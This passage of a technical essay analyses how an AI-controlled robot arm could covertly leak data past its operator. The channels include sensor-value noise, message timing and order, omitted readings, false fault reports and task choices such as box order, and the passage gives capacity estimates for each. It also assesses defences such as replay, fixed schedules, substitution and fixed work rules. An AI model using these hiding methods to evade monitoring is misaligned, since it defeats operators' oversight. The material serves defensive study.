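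The spread test on the invented arm follows the same law. If each reading that the software moves by one step carries one hidden bit, the increase in spread over $n$ readings reaches three times its uncertainty once the software has sent about $106\sqrt{n}$ bits. For one day's 52 million readings, that is 760,000 bits, or 8.8 bits a second. Over 100 days, the total rises to 7.6 million bits, but the average rate falls to 0.9 bits a second.

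These low rates depend on several assumptions:

- The imitation has to remain imperfect. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states the law only for imperfect steganography. A sender who makes $q$ equal to $p$ leaves nothing to count.
- The checker has to know the honest statistics precisely. To catch the arm's software after a day, it would have to know the honest spread to within 0.03%. A change of temperature in the hall could easily have a larger effect.
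- The errors must not depend on each other over long periods. Ker's simple proof treats them as independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extend the law to data in which each item depends on the one before.
- The sender and the reader need a long enough secret key, which tells them where the hidden data is. According to Ker, the key has to grow at least in proportion to the message. This is hardly an obstacle for a robot. At one bit of key per hidden bit, about six megabytes would last the arm's software ten years.

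*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the square-root law does not hold in every realistic model and cites schemes whose hidden data grows in proportion to the data sent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich reply, in effect, that neither side knows the statistics of complex material such as photographs perfectly, so probably no one will ever imitate it exactly. But a joint sensor's noise is much simpler than a photograph. An operator should therefore treat the law as a reason to keep and test long records, and calculate the limit from the accepted set.

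### Rounding, added noise and substitution

Testing cannot remove the room for hidden data, so the remaining option is to change the log before it leaves the hall. Lamshöft recommends giving sensor values no more digits than the process needs. The plant's flow readings had six decimal places, although two seemed to be enough.

The checker could round the arm's angles to steps of 0.3 degrees. Two rounded values would then both be acceptable only when the boundary between them falls inside the tolerance band, which is 0.03 degrees wide. If the joints stop at random angles, this happens in one reading out of ten, and each such reading can carry one bit. Coarser steps further reduce the average number of bits per reading, as the table shows.

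| Rounding step | Readings with two possible values | Average limit, bits per second | Limit with joints held at boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03° | 100% | 600 | 600 |
| 0.1° | 30% | 180 | 600 |
| 0.3° | 10% | 60 | 600 |
| 1° | 3% | 18 | 600 |

The last column shows the weakness of this remedy. A robot that can hold all six joints close to rounding boundaries can choose which way they round at every reading, whatever the step size. The checker can prevent this by shifting the boundaries by a new random amount for each reading and recording the shift in the outgoing log. Because the software cannot predict the boundaries, the limit stays at 60 bits a second even when the arm stands still.

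Adding random noise to each value makes any hidden message harder to read. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the band allows the software to move a value by at most $a$, the limit per reading is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{s^2}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

For the arm, $a$ is 0.015 degree. Noise of 0.005 degree reduces the limit to about 1,000 bits a second, and noise of 0.05 degree reduces it to 37. Rounding to 0.3 degree leaves 60 bits a second. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.087 degree, and bell-curve noise of that size leaves only 13 bits a second. The noise has to come from a random number generator that the AI can't predict or influence, and the reader must not learn the noise values either, because anyone who knew them could subtract them.

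Lamshöft proposes a related measure, in which a trusted device estimates each sensor's noise and replaces the last digits of its readings with random ones. The log still looks normal, but the random digits carry no information, so it has no more room for hidden data than if those digits had been cut off.

Less noise may be enough to disrupt a channel between a sender and reader who do not yet share a secret key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (2011) finds that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the data. The operator can't count on less noise being enough, because the arm's software and the reader may already share a key.

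Substitution leaves the least room for hidden data. The checker compares the robot's angle with the one in the record, then sends the recorded angle in its place. The robot can influence the outgoing value only by moving, so the values themselves have no room for hidden data. Any report of a disagreement must carry little information, because the robot can cause a disagreement deliberately. If the checker reported which of a minute's 36,000 readings had failed, the robot could send about 15 bits by choosing one, whereas reporting only whether any had failed would limit it to one bit a minute.

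For video, substitution is the only one of these remedies that removes the room for hidden data without ruining the picture. The recorder can tap the cable between the robot's camera and its computer and send out its own copy of the footage. The video still contains 60 million bits of noise a second, but the AI has not chosen them.

All three remedies can make wear harder to detect, because engineers look for it in the same fine detail that could hide a message. Suppose an encoder's ring has slipped off-centre, causing an error of 0.02 degree that repeats every turn. The table compares how well the outgoing log would reveal this fault.

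| Treatment of the log | Limit, bits per second | Typical error of one outgoing reading | Can an engineer see the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,970 | 0.003° | Yes, in a few readings |
| Rounding to 0.3°, fixed boundaries | 60 on average, up to 600 | 0.087° | Only while the joint moves across boundaries |
| Rounding to 0.3°, random boundaries | 60 | 0.087° | Yes, by averaging about 170 readings |
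| Added noise of 0.087° | 13 | 0.087° | Yes, by averaging about 170 readings |
| Substitution | 0 | 0.004° | No, because the cameras do not share the fault |

Averaging works for faults that develop slowly, but not for a bearing that sticks for a hundredth of a second, which might affect a single reading. Substitution gives the most accurate angles of the three remedies, but it removes every sign that the robot's own sensor is deteriorating, including a gradual increase in its noise.

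An operator can avoid much of this loss by storing the original log inside the hall and running the diagnosis there. Once a day, a trusted program could calculate three numbers for each joint: the noise, the error that repeats at every turn, and the largest deviation from the record. With 8 bits per number, the report would contain 144 bits. The robot could still influence those numbers by falsifying its readings, but it could send at most 144 bits a day this way, compared with about 257 million through the original log. If one of the numbers rises, an engineer can examine the original log in the hall.

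## Timing, order and missing messages

Even if the checker replaces every value in the log with one from the record, the robot may still choose when to send each message, in what order, and whether to send it at all. *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (Wendzel, Krätzer and colleagues, 2025) divides hiding methods into those that change a value and those that change how something occurs, such as how many packets there are or when one appears. *A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (2021) also lists deliberate loss as a method.

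The limit on hidden data covers these choices as long as $Y$ stands for everything a reader can observe. Write $V$ for the values in the log and $T$ for the pattern in which the messages arrive. Then

$$H(Y|R) = H(V|R) + H(T|V,R).$$

If the checker can reproduce every value, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large.

### Counting the possible patterns

A robot can send $n$ different messages in $n!$ orders, so the order alone can carry up to $\log_2 n!$ bits. Each message that the robot may leave out can carry up to one bit by being present or absent.

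Suppose a robot has three true readings to send, from its shoulder, elbow and wrist. It can send them in six orders, so the order can carry 2.58 bits. If the robot may also leave out any of them, there are 16 patterns: one with no readings, three with one, six with two and six with all three. The 16 patterns can carry 4 bits. This is less than the sum of 2.58 bits for order and 3 bits for omission, because leaving out readings leaves fewer to put in order.

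Suppose the invented arm sends the six readings of each 10-millisecond round as separate messages, each labelled with its joint. The table shows what different freedoms would allow at 100 rounds a second. The last row assumes that all six messages leave together and that the reader can distinguish 100 moments within a round.

| What the software may choose | Patterns per round | Bits per round | Bits per second |
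|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order, but each message moves at most one place | 13 | 3.7 | 370 |
| Which readings are missing | 64 | 6.0 | 600 |
| Any order | 720 | 9.5 | 950 |
| Any order, and which readings are missing | 1,957 | 10.9 | 1,090 |
| Only the moment of sending | 100 | 6.6 | 660 |

A robot with all these freedoms could send about 1,760 bits a second without falsifying a single angle.

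A sender who wants to avoid long delays can't move messages far, which limits how much information their order can carry. Chakinala, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues calculate this limit in *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels*. If each message in a long stream may move at most one place, the number of possible orders grows by a factor of 1.618 (the golden ratio) with each message, which allows 0.69 bits per message. If messages may move up to ten places, the limit rises to roughly 3 bits per message.

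Limiting how many messages can go missing also helps, but less than one might expect. If the checker allows 1% of the arm's 600 messages a second to go missing, the choice of which messages to drop can still carry 48 bits of information a second.

### Replaying the timing as well as the output

Deterministic replay can expose a message that the software left out or sent in the wrong order, but it usually doesn't reproduce the original send times. *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay* (Chen, Moore and colleagues, 2014) describes a form of replay that reproduces them.

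In one test, a simple program that filled four megabytes of memory with zeros sometimes took nearly three times as long as in its fastest run. Recording and replaying also involve different work, which changes the timing further. During replay, one existing system skipped a 13-second wait for input because the input was already recorded.

Their own system, Sanity, removes or reduces the causes of variation one by one:

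- A second processor core handles signals from devices, so they rarely disturb the core that runs the program.
- The program switches between threads after a fixed number of instructions.
- The processor's caches, which hold recently used data, start empty, and the program gets the same physical memory in every run.
- Every request to the disk takes as long as the slowest one would.
- Features that change the processor's speed stay off.

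Sanity also ensures that the processor carries out the same steps during recording and replay. When the program requests the time, for example, Sanity always reads both the current time and the value in its file, then writes one of them back. A mask (a pattern of ones and zeros) keeps the current time during recording and the stored value during replay.

In a test with 100 one-minute recordings of a file server, the replay's duration was within 1% of the original in 97% of cases, and the largest difference was 1.85%. The gaps between individual messages also matched to within 1.85%.

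Chen and colleagues then made the server leak data through four timing channels. The first sent a packet or stayed silent, the second reused delays from ordinary traffic, and the third imitated the statistics of ordinary traffic. The fourth sent only one bit in every 100 packets, as someone stealing a password might. They compared Sanity with four statistical tests. In the table, a score of 1 means a detector separated leaking from clean traffic perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

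| Detector | Packet or silence | Reused delays | Imitated statistics | One bit per 100 packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of delays | 1.000 | 0.457 | 0.223 | 0.751 |
| Overall distribution of delays | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.412 | 0.813 |
| Regularity over time | 1.000 | 0.726 | 0.527 | 0.532 |
| Repeated patterns | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.638 |
| Sanity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

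The statistical tests check for traffic that is unusual overall, so a slow or careful sender can evade them. Sanity compares each timing gap with the one the program should have produced, so it works even when the sender's encoding is unknown.

A sender can still use delays smaller than the replay error, which is 0.14 milliseconds for the server's typical gap of 7.4 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues consider such a channel impractical because random network delays between their two universities, with a median of 0.18 milliseconds, would obscure the signal. But a sender who can repeat the message or add error correction would only be slowed by this noise. If the network delays followed a bell curve with that median, the formula for added noise from the previous section would allow about 0.18 bits per message, or 24 bits a second. A reader on a short private cable with a tenth of the noise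 could receive up to about 330 bits a second. Network noise is therefore not a reliable defense against these small delays, although a checker that accumulated evidence over many messages might detect some of the senders.

Sanity is also far from ready for a robot. The team built their own Java virtual machine for it, which runs programs on a single core and lacks the compiler that makes ordinary Java fast. On five numerical benchmarks, its running time ranged from about the same as that of Oracle's standard version to 134 times as long. Replay needs a machine of the same type, and Chen and colleagues cannot guarantee that they found every cause of variation. The experiments also did not include graphics processors, which many robots use to run their policies.

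### Releasing messages on a fixed schedule

Taking away the robot's control over timing is simpler than checking it. The gateway for AI clusters described earlier releases packets on a schedule, and a smaller device could do this for the arm. It would wait for the end of each round, arrange the six readings by joint number, and send them as one 120-bit block every 10 milliseconds by its own clock. If a reading had not arrived, the device would insert the recorded value. The robot's software could then not change the timing, order or number of readings sent.

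The gateway also has to pad each message to a standard length. If the robot can send an error report of any length from 1 to 256 bytes, the length alone can carry 8 bits of information, even if the gateway blanks out the text. The gateway should also replace the robot's time stamps with its own, since the robot could otherwise encode a message in them.

If nobody else can supply a program's output, a late result remains visible. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a system, Deterland, that limits this leak for whole virtual machines. Deterland divides time into equal intervals. The program inside can't read a real clock, only an artificial one that counts its instructions. The program may execute a fixed number of instructions in each interval, and Deterland holds everything it sends until the next interval begins. Deterland also holds incoming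 data until the end of an interval.

The timing then shows an outside observer only whether the program finished its instructions before the deadline, which is at most one bit per interval. With intervals of 1 millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits a second, and Wu and Ford estimate that around 100 bits a second leaked in their tests. If the operator sets the number of instructions low enough that the processor always finishes in time, nothing leaks through the timing, but much of the processor's capacity goes unused. The margin has to cover the slowest instructions, because someone could write software that uses them deliberately to leak information.

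In Deterland, the number of messages that leave together and their order depend only on the program, its starting state and its inputs. A checker could therefore reproduce both by ordinary replay, even though Deterland does not limit the number or fix the order.

Data that goes in and comes out again takes two to three intervals longer than usual. Longer intervals reduce the leak but increase this delay:

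| Interval | Largest timing leak | Added delay | Movement of a joint at 90 degrees a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 bits per second | 2–3 milliseconds | 0.2–0.3° |
| 10 milliseconds | 100 bits per second | 20–30 milliseconds | 1.8–2.7° |
| 100 milliseconds | 10 bits per second | 200–300 milliseconds | 18–27° |

This slows some programs much more than others. At 1 millisecond, calculations ran at almost normal speed, but network programs lost up to half their throughput and databases up to 60%. Programs that waited for each disk request to finish before making the next ran about ten times slower. At 10 milliseconds, the MySQL database became unusable.

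A robot can avoid most of these drawbacks because its log is not part of its control loop. If the operator delays only the log, the arm still reacts to its sensors at full speed. A technician checking for wear will hardly mind if the data arrives a third of a second late, or even an hour late. A remote supervisor who may have to stop the arm needs it much sooner, so the operator may want to send the supervisor very few values in a fast stream and put the rest in a slow one.

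### Faults that only the robot reports

Sensors fail, and technicians need to know when. But a robot that is allowed to report these failures can also report false ones. Suppose the arm's software reports one missed sensor reading each day. It can choose any of six joints and 8.64 million rounds, so the report can carry nearly 26 bits. Ceiling cameras can't disprove the report, because they show where the joint was but not whether its sensor was working.

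To settle the question, the checker needs a record of the sensor's state. The sealed input recorder can supply one if it taps the sensor's cable. If a valid reading was on the cable at the time, the claim is false and the gateway can send that reading. If the cable was silent, the checker can itself report the failure. The robot's report doesn't need to leave the hall in either case.

The robot could also cause a real failure, for example by cutting the sensor's power or starting a calibration at a moment it chooses. The record would then confirm the failure, and the time of the failure could carry the same 26 bits. This is another reason to keep the sensor's power and settings out of the robot's control.

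Failures inside the robot's computer are harder to verify. Suppose the recorder shows that all the inputs arrived, but the software sent no result. A replay can establish that the program should have produced one, but because it runs on a healthy computer, it can't show whether the original had a memory fault or the software deliberately withheld the result. If the checker tolerated one missed round in a thousand, the software could send 1.1 bits of information a second, or almost 100,000 bits a day, by choosing which rounds to miss.

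The operator can reduce this by reporting failures less precisely. The gateway could hold each hour of the log until the hour is over, then release it only if it has no unexplained gaps. Gaps could then convey at most one bit an hour, or 24 bits a day. But the gateway would withhold the log for exactly the hours when something went wrong, so a technician would have to come to the hall and read the original.

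### Pointing to data that is already true

A robot can also send a message by referring to a true entry in its log. Suppose the arm's software adds a maintenance note asking technicians to check the elbow's angle at 14:03:07.42. The checker confirms that the logged angle is correct. But the software chose that moment from the day's 8.64 million rounds, and that choice can carry 23 bits.

*DYST (Did You See That?)* (Wendzel, Schmidbauer and colleagues, 2022) studies this method in computer networks and calls it a history covert channel. The sender waits until another device's ordinary traffic happens to match the next part of the secret under a rule agreed with the reader. It then sends a harmless message whose timing marks the match. The sender does not alter the traffic it points to, so a defender can look only for the message that marks the match.

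The early version took about half an hour on average to send a message of 13 to 15 characters over a home network. In a separate test, only 4% of characters arrived correctly, and safeguards raised this to 56% but made transmission several times slower. Weissenborn and Wendzel (2025) report a faster version in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. It typically sent about 0.1 bits a second in live tests limited to traffic that every device could see, but averaged 121 bits a second when the team generated 120 suitable packets a second. Two common statistical tests of message timing could not distinguish traffic with these signals from traffic without them.

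Wendzel and Schmidbauer's team describe the method as amplification, because a signal that they count as one bit can deliver a longer piece of the secret. The extra bits come from the choice of when to signal, so the sender still can't exceed the limit on hidden data. With 8-bit pieces, a match occurs on average once in 256 packets, so the channel carries 8/256, or 0.031 bits per packet. A signal that appears after one packet in 256 has an entropy of 0.037 bits per packet, which is slightly more, so a checker that counts every possible sending time has already included this channel.

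A fixed schedule removes signals that depend on timing, but a note that names an earlier entry can still carry a signal through the choice of entry. The checker therefore has to count how many entries the robot could have named. The checker can also select the entries itself by a fixed rule, such as taking each joint's fastest movement in that day's camera recordings. The software could then influence the selection only by changing how the arm moves.

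## Messages carried by the robot's actions

Suppose a robot arm has to move ten boxes from a tray to a shelf, in any order. The log matches accurate footage from the ceiling cameras, and a replay of the software produces the same commands. The checker can reproduce the whole log, so the residual is zero. But the arm could have moved the boxes in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders, so its choice of order can convey up to $\log_2 10! \approx 21.8$ bits to an accomplice who knows the code. If the arm clears a tray every two minutes, it can convey up to about 15,700 bits a day.

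The limit on hidden data counts this message in its first term, $I(S;R)$, the amount that the record itself reveals about the secret. Cross-checking reduces only the second term. Better cameras don't help, because they record the signal more accurately, and a checker that replaces the robot's angles with the recorded ones passes the signal on. If the message is encrypted, an operator won't find a connection by comparing the box orders with the secret.

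A robot can also signal with movements too small to notice. Suppose its software adds a slight wobble to each joint. Let $B$ be the range of frequencies the motors can follow, in hertz, $P$ the average square of the wobble, and $N$ the average square of the measurement error within that range. The limit for each joint is then

$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ bits per second}.$$

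If $B$ is 5 hertz, a tenth of the power of the cameras' error lies in this range, because the error of 0.004 degree spreads evenly over frequencies up to 50 hertz. A wobble of 0.005 degree, which moves the end of the arm by less than a tenth of a millimetre, could then carry about 20 bits a second per joint, or 120 for all six. This assumes the reader knows exactly how the arm would have moved without the wobble, which real readers don't. The experiments below achieved less than 1 bit a second.

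### Gestures, watermarks and hidden messages

Some robots move in ways that let people nearby anticipate what they will do next. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes Dragan and colleagues' distinction between predictable movement, which matches an observer's expectations, and legible movement, which makes the goal easy to infer before the robot reaches it. When reaching for the left of two cups, a predictable arm moves straight towards it, while a legible arm first swings out to the left so that people don't think it is heading for the other cup.

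In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people steered a robot that inferred their goal and revealed its guess by taking a detour. The detour lengthened the average task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, but users put in 27% less effort. Anyone watching, including the operator, can read such a movement.

A watermark is a faint pattern that identifies where something came from. In a robot's movement, it can show which policy is in control, but only to someone with the secret key. It conveys a single bit, since the pattern is either present or absent. Reading a hidden message also requires a key, but the sender chooses the message's content.

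An operator may well want gestures and watermarks, but an approved watermark could hide a secret message, because an inspector would already expect an unusual pattern. The operator should therefore generate the watermark pattern and keep the key away from the robot's AI.

### The one-bit watermark

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a watermark that an auditor can detect by observing the robot from outside, even on video. It is meant to let owners recognise a stolen policy and regulators check which policy a vehicle is running. Many policies include some randomness in every command. The watermark replaces this randomness with a keyed pattern that leaves the probabilities of each single command unchanged.

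The auditor measures how closely the observed movement follows the pattern. This measure, called coherency, runs from 0 to 1. If the robot's mechanics respond in a constant, linear way, its square at each frequency is

$$|C|^2 = \frac{r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the strength of the pattern relative to everything else at that frequency, including the robot's ordinary movement and measurement noise. If the two are equally strong, the result is 0.5. If the pattern has a tenth of the strength, it is 0.09. The robot's weight and friction do not appear in the formula, so the auditor does not need to know them.

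In the main test, a multi-camera motion-capture system tracked a small wheeled robot as it drove to random targets. Each of the 40 comparisons used 50 seconds of driving with the watermark and 50 without. The method reliably distinguished the two, and in simulations of other robots it did so almost perfectly, even from camera footage. Detectors with the wrong key failed. In two of the simulated tasks, the watermark remained detectable when 20% of the measurements were lost. With the real robot's data, detection got worse only when Amir and colleagues turned the viewing plane by more than 60 degrees around both axes.

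One bit in 50 seconds is 0.02 bits a second. The auditor always had a full view of the robot in the tests, so detection would probably be harder in a crowded hall.

### From one bit to short messages

Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, extended the watermark to carry any message. Their stated purpose is to let auditors, safety monitors and regulators read messages from a robot's movement when radio is unavailable, jammed or untrusted. For example, a vehicle could report which fleet protocol it follows, or a robot could identify its operator.

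The simulated tasks were moving to one of eight places, landing a spacecraft, reaching for targets with a two-jointed arm, and playing football with three robots on each side. The auditor used only video in these tasks. The experiments also included four real wheeled robots with motion capture. The table gives message times at which the auditor's accuracy reached 100%.

| Task | Message | Time | Bits per second |
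|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 3 bits | 5.5 s | 0.54 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 3 bits | 5.8 s | 0.52 |
| Moving to a goal | 3 bits | 10.8 s | 0.28 |
| Football, three robots together | 6 bits | 51.6 s | 0.12 |
| Four real robots together | 8 bits | 10 s | 0.80 |

Each real robot contributed 2 bits, enough to identify which of four places it was heading for. The auditor knew the robots' destinations after ten seconds, when they had covered about a quarter of their routes. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 83%.

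Longer messages are harder to deliver because a single error spoils the whole message. In the landing task, each of the five parts of a 10-bit message arrived correctly 98% of the time, but the whole message arrived correctly only 90% of the time. Chang, Amir and colleagues suggest error correction as the next step.

The signal hides the content of a message but not its presence, and the team does not claim that the signal is undetectable. Someone without the key who had recordings of the robot's normal movement could find extra energy in one range of frequencies. If the key stayed the same, repeated messages would also resemble each other. The team leaves formal tests of concealment to future work.

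A reader with the wrong key did about as well as guessing. It got 12.1% of messages right in the goal task, where chance was 12.5%, and 14.7% in the landing task, slightly above chance.

Monitoring the robot's performance would not reveal the messages either. They had no detectable effect on performance in the three simulated tasks with 3-bit messages. In football, ordinary random noise of the same size lowered the scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.88, compared with 0.90 when the robot's actions carried a message.

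### An honest robot that carries someone else's message

*Cyber-Physical Steganography in Robotic Motion Control* (Chang, Lin and Echizen, 2025) describes a sender who places an object near a robot in the same room, without ever touching its software. The policy reacts to the changed scene, and the arm follows a slightly different path. An accomplice outside, posing as a maintenance worker, receives the robot's motion data and reads the message from the path.

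The team simulated four tasks: closing a drawer, moving a can near an apple, picking up another can, and putting an aubergine in a basket. Two vision-language-action models controlled the arms. For each task, the researchers recorded 25 paths with objects of random shape and position, and one path without them. They considered sets of two to eight possible messages, so each completed task could convey 1 to 3 bits.

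More bits per task would require far more preparation. The sender has to find, by trial and error in a simulator, at least one object that produces each possible message. For $n$ messages, the average number of trials is

$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is about 22 for eight messages (3 bits) but about 7,700 for 1,024 messages (10 bits).

Chang, Lin and Echizen did not test the method on a real robot, and they acknowledge that their decoding is sensitive to errors. The real arm would have to follow the simulated path very closely, which is hard because simulators differ so much from reality. The evidence for secrecy is also thin. The objects made some paths longer and others shorter in no obvious pattern, which the researchers call only an initial indication of secrecy.

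Replay cannot detect this signal, because the robot's policy has not been altered. The sealed recorder's images include the object, so the trusted copy of the policy responds to them exactly as the robot did. The only evidence is the object itself, which the ceiling cameras also film. An operator can control what enters the hall and compare the scene with an approved layout before each task.

For most secrets, this threat is less serious than it looks, because a person who can leave the hall can memorize a password and walk out with it. It matters more if the sender can't leave or otherwise communicate, or is another AI-controlled machine that can move objects.

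### Signals in ordinary decisions

The order of the ten boxes is an example of discretion, the freedom to choose among acceptable actions. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) studies how much information an agent can convey through such choices while still doing its task well.

In one example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. If it always takes the best action, its choices convey nothing. If it takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for another, it conveys one bit and loses half a point on average. An operator therefore has to count nearly equal options as well as exact ties. A robot that may take 5% longer than necessary can convey more through its choice of route than one that must always take the fastest route.

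Their method takes a policy that makes some of its choices at random and uses the message to determine those choices. Each action's probability, averaged over all messages, stays the same. Encrypted messages look random, so no statistical test of the actions can detect them. A statistical test could detect the signal that Chang, Amir and colleagues built, because its pattern links each movement to the ones before.

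The entropy of the policy's choices limits how much information the robot's actions can convey, so a policy that nearly always picks the same grip can convey much less than one that picks each of two grips half the time.

Sokota and colleagues tested the method on two simulated games. In Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the actions carried a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 bits. In the video game Pong, they carried a picture of 22 by 22 pixels, or 484 bits. The receiver recovered both pictures without error, and the game scores were at or near the maximum.

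The messages also survived some interference. When the simulator replaced 5% of the actions with random ones, the picture from Cartpole looked almost unchanged. The picture from Pong still arrived intact, but the player won only about 80% of its games. When half of the actions were random, both the messages and the play degraded badly.

The receiver in these games saw exactly which action the simulator carried out. A tiny wobble in a joint is much harder to read from video, but almost any camera can show which box an arm picks up. A robot may therefore signal more reliably through large, ordinary choices than through small movements.

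### Replay, seeds and fixed rules

No single defence stops all these signals. The table shows how the main ones affect three different senders.

| Defence | Small movements that other software adds | The policy's own choices | Objects that a person places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the operator's seeds | Exposes them | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed rule for the order of work | No effect | Removes signals in the order | Little effect |
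| Smoothing the released trajectories | Slows the message | No effect on large choices | Blurs small changes of path |
| Keeping video and trajectories inside | Blocks the message | Blocks the message | Blocks the message |

If other software adds a message to the commands on the motor cables, replaying the policy from the sealed recorder's images exposes it. In the experiments by Chang, Amir and colleagues, the typical size of the added movements was 3% of the robot's speed in the goal task and 20% of the base speed on the real robots. A replay that reproduced the commands to within 1% would easily expose either. Rounding differences between two runs of the network still leave a small amount of room for a message.

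The main cost is a second computer and storage for the camera images, which took up about 390 gigabytes a day in the earlier example. The checker also has to finish before the video or log leaves the hall, and that delay is a problem for anyone who needs to supervise the robot live.

Replay does not protect against a policy that contains the unwanted behaviour. Crandall and colleagues' method of replaying with a different secret can show whether a stored password affects the robot's movements, but the simplest protection is never to store the password where the policy can read it.

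If the policy makes random choices, the operator also has to supply the seed, so that the robot's software cannot use those choices to send a message. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, prove a related result for cryptographic programs. If a program makes enough random choices, an attacker can replace it with a version that leaks a secret, and no feasible test can distinguish the two versions' outputs. An attacker cannot do this to a program that makes no random choices, because each input has only one correct output and any other output reveals the change.

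Randomness also limits the size of the leak. Berndt and Liśkiewicz note that a program with 10 bits of randomness can reliably hide at most 10 bits in one output. Once the operator supplies the seed, the robot's software has no randomness of its own. But this result concerns software and does not cover choices the approved policy makes because of what its cameras show.

Random numbers from the operator should not make the robot perform worse, as long as they have the same distribution as the numbers they replace. The operator may even be able to use the same numbers every time. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) used one carefully chosen set of numbers in place of fresh ones in policies that turn random starting numbers into movements. This improved performance on 46 of 51 tasks.

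To find a good set of starting numbers for picking up a block with a real arm, Patil and colleagues tried six sets in 150 attempts, which took about half an hour. The best set raised the success rate from 80% to 98%, while another succeeded only twice in 50 attempts. Whoever chooses the starting numbers can therefore steer what the robot visibly does, which is a strong reason not to leave the choice to the robot's software. A constant set also makes the robot act identically in identical situations, a drawback they acknowledge.

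A fixed rule removes the arm's discretion. For example, the operator could require it to take the nearest box first and, if two are equally near, the one with the lower number. The table shows what different rules would allow if the arm clears 720 trays a day.

| What the policy may choose | Possible orders | Bits per tray | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 15,700 |
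| Either of the two nearest boxes each time | 512 | 9.0 | 6,480 |
| Fixed order, but it may refuse one box | 11 | 3.5 | 2,490 |
| Fixed order, no exceptions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A rule can't reliably restrict the robot's choices if the robot supplies the measurements the rule depends on. If the robot determines which of two boxes is nearer, for example, it can misreport the distances and still choose either box. A trusted planner should therefore calculate the order from the ceiling cameras and tell the robot which box to take.

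Exceptions are harder to avoid, because a real arm will sometimes fail to grip a box. The operator could have the arm stop and wait for help each time, but this loses working time and still lets the policy signal by stopping. Taking the nearest box first may also make the total route longer. The rule covers only the order, so the policy can still choose how to grip each box, how fast to move and exactly where to put the box down. A choice of four acceptable orientations for each box would alone add 20 bits per tray.

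### Changing or withholding what outsiders see

*Informed stego-systems in active warden context* (2008) follows Cox in defining an "active warden" as a warden who alters messages before delivery. The operator can act as an active warden by adding noise to the joint angles in the outgoing log or smoothing out small movements.

A thief who had obtained the robot's policy might add noise to the robot's commands to remove the message. Chang, Amir and colleagues measured how well their signal survives such noise, using 3-bit messages of 12 seconds each in the goal task.

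Even a message that usually arrives wrong can convey some information, because the sender can repeat it or use an error-correcting code. Let $a$ be the share of messages that the reader gets right, and suppose that errors fall equally on the other seven possibilities. Then each message can still convey

$$3 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 7 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. The last column below assumes that the robot signals all day.

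| Noise relative to the signal | Messages read correctly | Bits per message | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 | 21,600 |
| 0.83 times | 98.5% | 2.85 | 20,500 |
| 1.67 times | 67% | 1.16 | 8,300 |
| 3.33 times | 24.5% | 0.08 | 560 |
| 5 times | 16.5% | 0.01 | 70 |

When the noise is 3.33 times as large as the signal, three out of four messages arrive wrong, but a patient sender could still deliver several passwords a day. The noise therefore has to be much larger than the signal, and the operator doesn't know how large the signal is.

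Noise in the commands can also make the robot fail at its task. In the landing task, noise of 0.83 times the signal left every message readable but reduced successful landings from 79.2% to 6.8%. Adding noise only to the outgoing log lets the robot move normally, but the figures in the table are then only a rough guide, because noise in the log, unlike noise in the commands, does not pass through the robot's mechanics.

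Filtering out the frequencies that carry the signal worked better. A mild filter reduced the share of correct messages to 22.5%, and a stronger one reduced it to chance level. But the researchers gave the filter the right range of frequencies, which an operator would first have to find.

Without that knowledge, the operator can remove all fast movements from the outgoing log. If the log shows only movements slower than 0.5 hertz instead of 5, the most information the arm's tiny wobble can carry falls from about 120 bits a second to 22. The drop is less than tenfold because the sender can put the whole wobble into the slower range, where there is less measurement noise. The filtering also hides vibrations and short jolts from technicians.

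Subtracting the watermark exactly would do the least damage, but it may not be possible. Amir and colleagues argue that nobody can cancel the watermark without the key. Chang, Amir and colleagues are more cautious, because each moment of the watermark is related to the one just before, so a program trained on the robot's past movements might predict part of it. Neither team tested such a program.

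Reasonable smoothing cannot hide the order in which an arm moves ten boxes, so the operator has to withhold the trajectories and video altogether to remove that signal. The checker could instead report only that the tray is empty and all ten boxes are on the shelf. Engineers would then have to examine movements inside the hall, and an investigator would learn little from the report after an accident. If the law requires a remote supervisor, at least one person outside has to see what the robot is doing. The operator can choose that person carefully and prevent recording, but the supervisor could still write down the order of the boxes by hand.

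Outsiders who have no access to the video may also see the robot's movements through a window or on a visitor's phone. Encrypting the video does not fully hide the movements, because the size and timing of the data packets can change with the robot's activity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, cites studies that identified the movements of industrial robots from encrypted traffic. A constant stream of equal-sized packets prevents this, but it requires sending as much data when the robot stands still as when it moves.

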